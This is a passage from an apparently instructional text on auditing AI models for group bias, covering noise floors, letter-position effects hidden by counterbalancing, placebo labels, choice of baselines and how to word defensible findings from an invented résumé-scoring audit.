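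The noise floor also needs the right baseline. If the model approves 60% of the reference group and 70% of the other, the expected flip rate is 46%. Repeated runs on the reference group disagree 48% of the time, so an auditor who measured only that group would find fewer flips than noise alone seems to produce. Averaging over both groups gives a floor of 45%, one point below the flip rate. It is better to count the flips in each direction and compare the two counts.

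A measured bias of zero can also come from a model that ignores the question. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas. Each option was labelled A half the time and B the other half, to cancel any preference for a letter. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so each option received 50%, as it would from a model with no preference between them. DeepSeek's model mostly repeated the same letter in both arrangements on all 18 dilemmas, but on only 22% of them with reasoning enabled. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of dilemmas on which a model mostly repeats the same letter next to any result near 50%.

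### A complete report

The invented résumé scores can be extended into a full audit. The main claim, fixed in advance, is that the model scores B and C differently. The auditor also adds a placebo label, "left-handed", which scores 6.2. Won and colleagues likewise compare the effects of a persona with those of an unrelated introduction, because any added text can change the answers.

| Part of the report | Entry |
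|---|---|
| Material | 300 résumés in five versions each, with five runs per version |
| Edit | A line stating group A, B or C; a line stating that the applicant is left-handed; or no line |
| Average scores | No line 5.9, left-handed 6.2, A 6.3, B 6.6, C 6.0 |
| Pairwise contrasts | B minus C +0.6, B minus A +0.3, A minus C +0.3, each with a 95% interval of ±0.08 |
| Same prompt run again | The average changes by 0.01 |
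| Résumé without the line, reworded | The average changes by up to 0.12 |

The auditor considers three baselines defensible for describing a single group:

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line (5.9) | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Left-handed (6.2) | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Equal-weight mean of A, B and C (6.3) | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

B's measured bias has the same sign under all three baselines. C's sign changes with the baseline, and its only positive result is smaller than the change caused by harmless rewording. The labelling effect is +0.4, but adding an irrelevant detail raises the score by 0.3, so most of the labelling effect may have nothing to do with the groups.

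The auditor could defend these sentences:

- "The model scored the same résumés 0.6 points higher when they stated group B than when they stated group C (95% interval 0.52 to 0.68)."
- "Stating group B raised the average score by 0.7 points compared with stating nothing, and by 0.4 compared with stating that the applicant was left-handed."
- "Group C scored slightly above résumés with no added line and below résumés with an irrelevant one, so we do not describe its result as a bonus or a penalty."

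Other sentences sound similar but go beyond the evidence:

| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The model is biased against group C." | It gives no comparison, and C's sign depends on the baseline. |
| "The model favours all three groups." | This holds only against résumés with no added line, and C's +0.1 could come from wording. |
| "The model treats group A fairly." | A is at zero only because its score equals the average of the groups in the test. |
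| "Group B gets 0.6 points more than it deserves." | The audit has no evidence of what any résumé deserves. |
| "Applicants from group C will get fewer jobs." | The audit measured scores for résumés with explicit labels, and did not test names or hiring decisions. |

### Do several baselines make a report unreadable?

Researchers can report every pairwise contrast, but six models and fourteen groups produce 546 of them before anyone changes the baseline. Few people will read them all, and a reader who wants a particular answer can probably find a number to support it. A company choosing between two models also needs a short summary.

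The summary can give one result, the contrast that the auditor chose in advance. The main table can then list fifteen averages per model instead of contrasts, one for each of the fourteen groups and one for the control. Readers can calculate any difference from these averages.

Johfre and Freese give examples of tables without a reference group. In one, married Americans place themselves at an average of 6.404 on a ten-point scale of social position and unmarried Americans at 6.091, with the difference of 0.313 on the next line. Adjusting for household income reduces the difference to 0.033. Readers can see both averages and the gap without having to work out which group is the reference.

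They also suggest comparing each group with everyone outside it, which they call a binary contrast. On the same scale, White Americans are 0.099 above the overall average but 0.280 above everyone else. The first figure is smaller because White people make up about 65% of the sample. Binary contrasts are useful when groups differ greatly in size, but subtracting one from another does not give the gap between the two groups, so an audit that uses them still needs to publish the averages.

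One sentence is enough to report the extra baselines when a group's measured bias has the same sign under all of them. If the sign reverses, a short table like the one for A, B and C is worth the space, because readers need to know about the reversal before they repeat the result.
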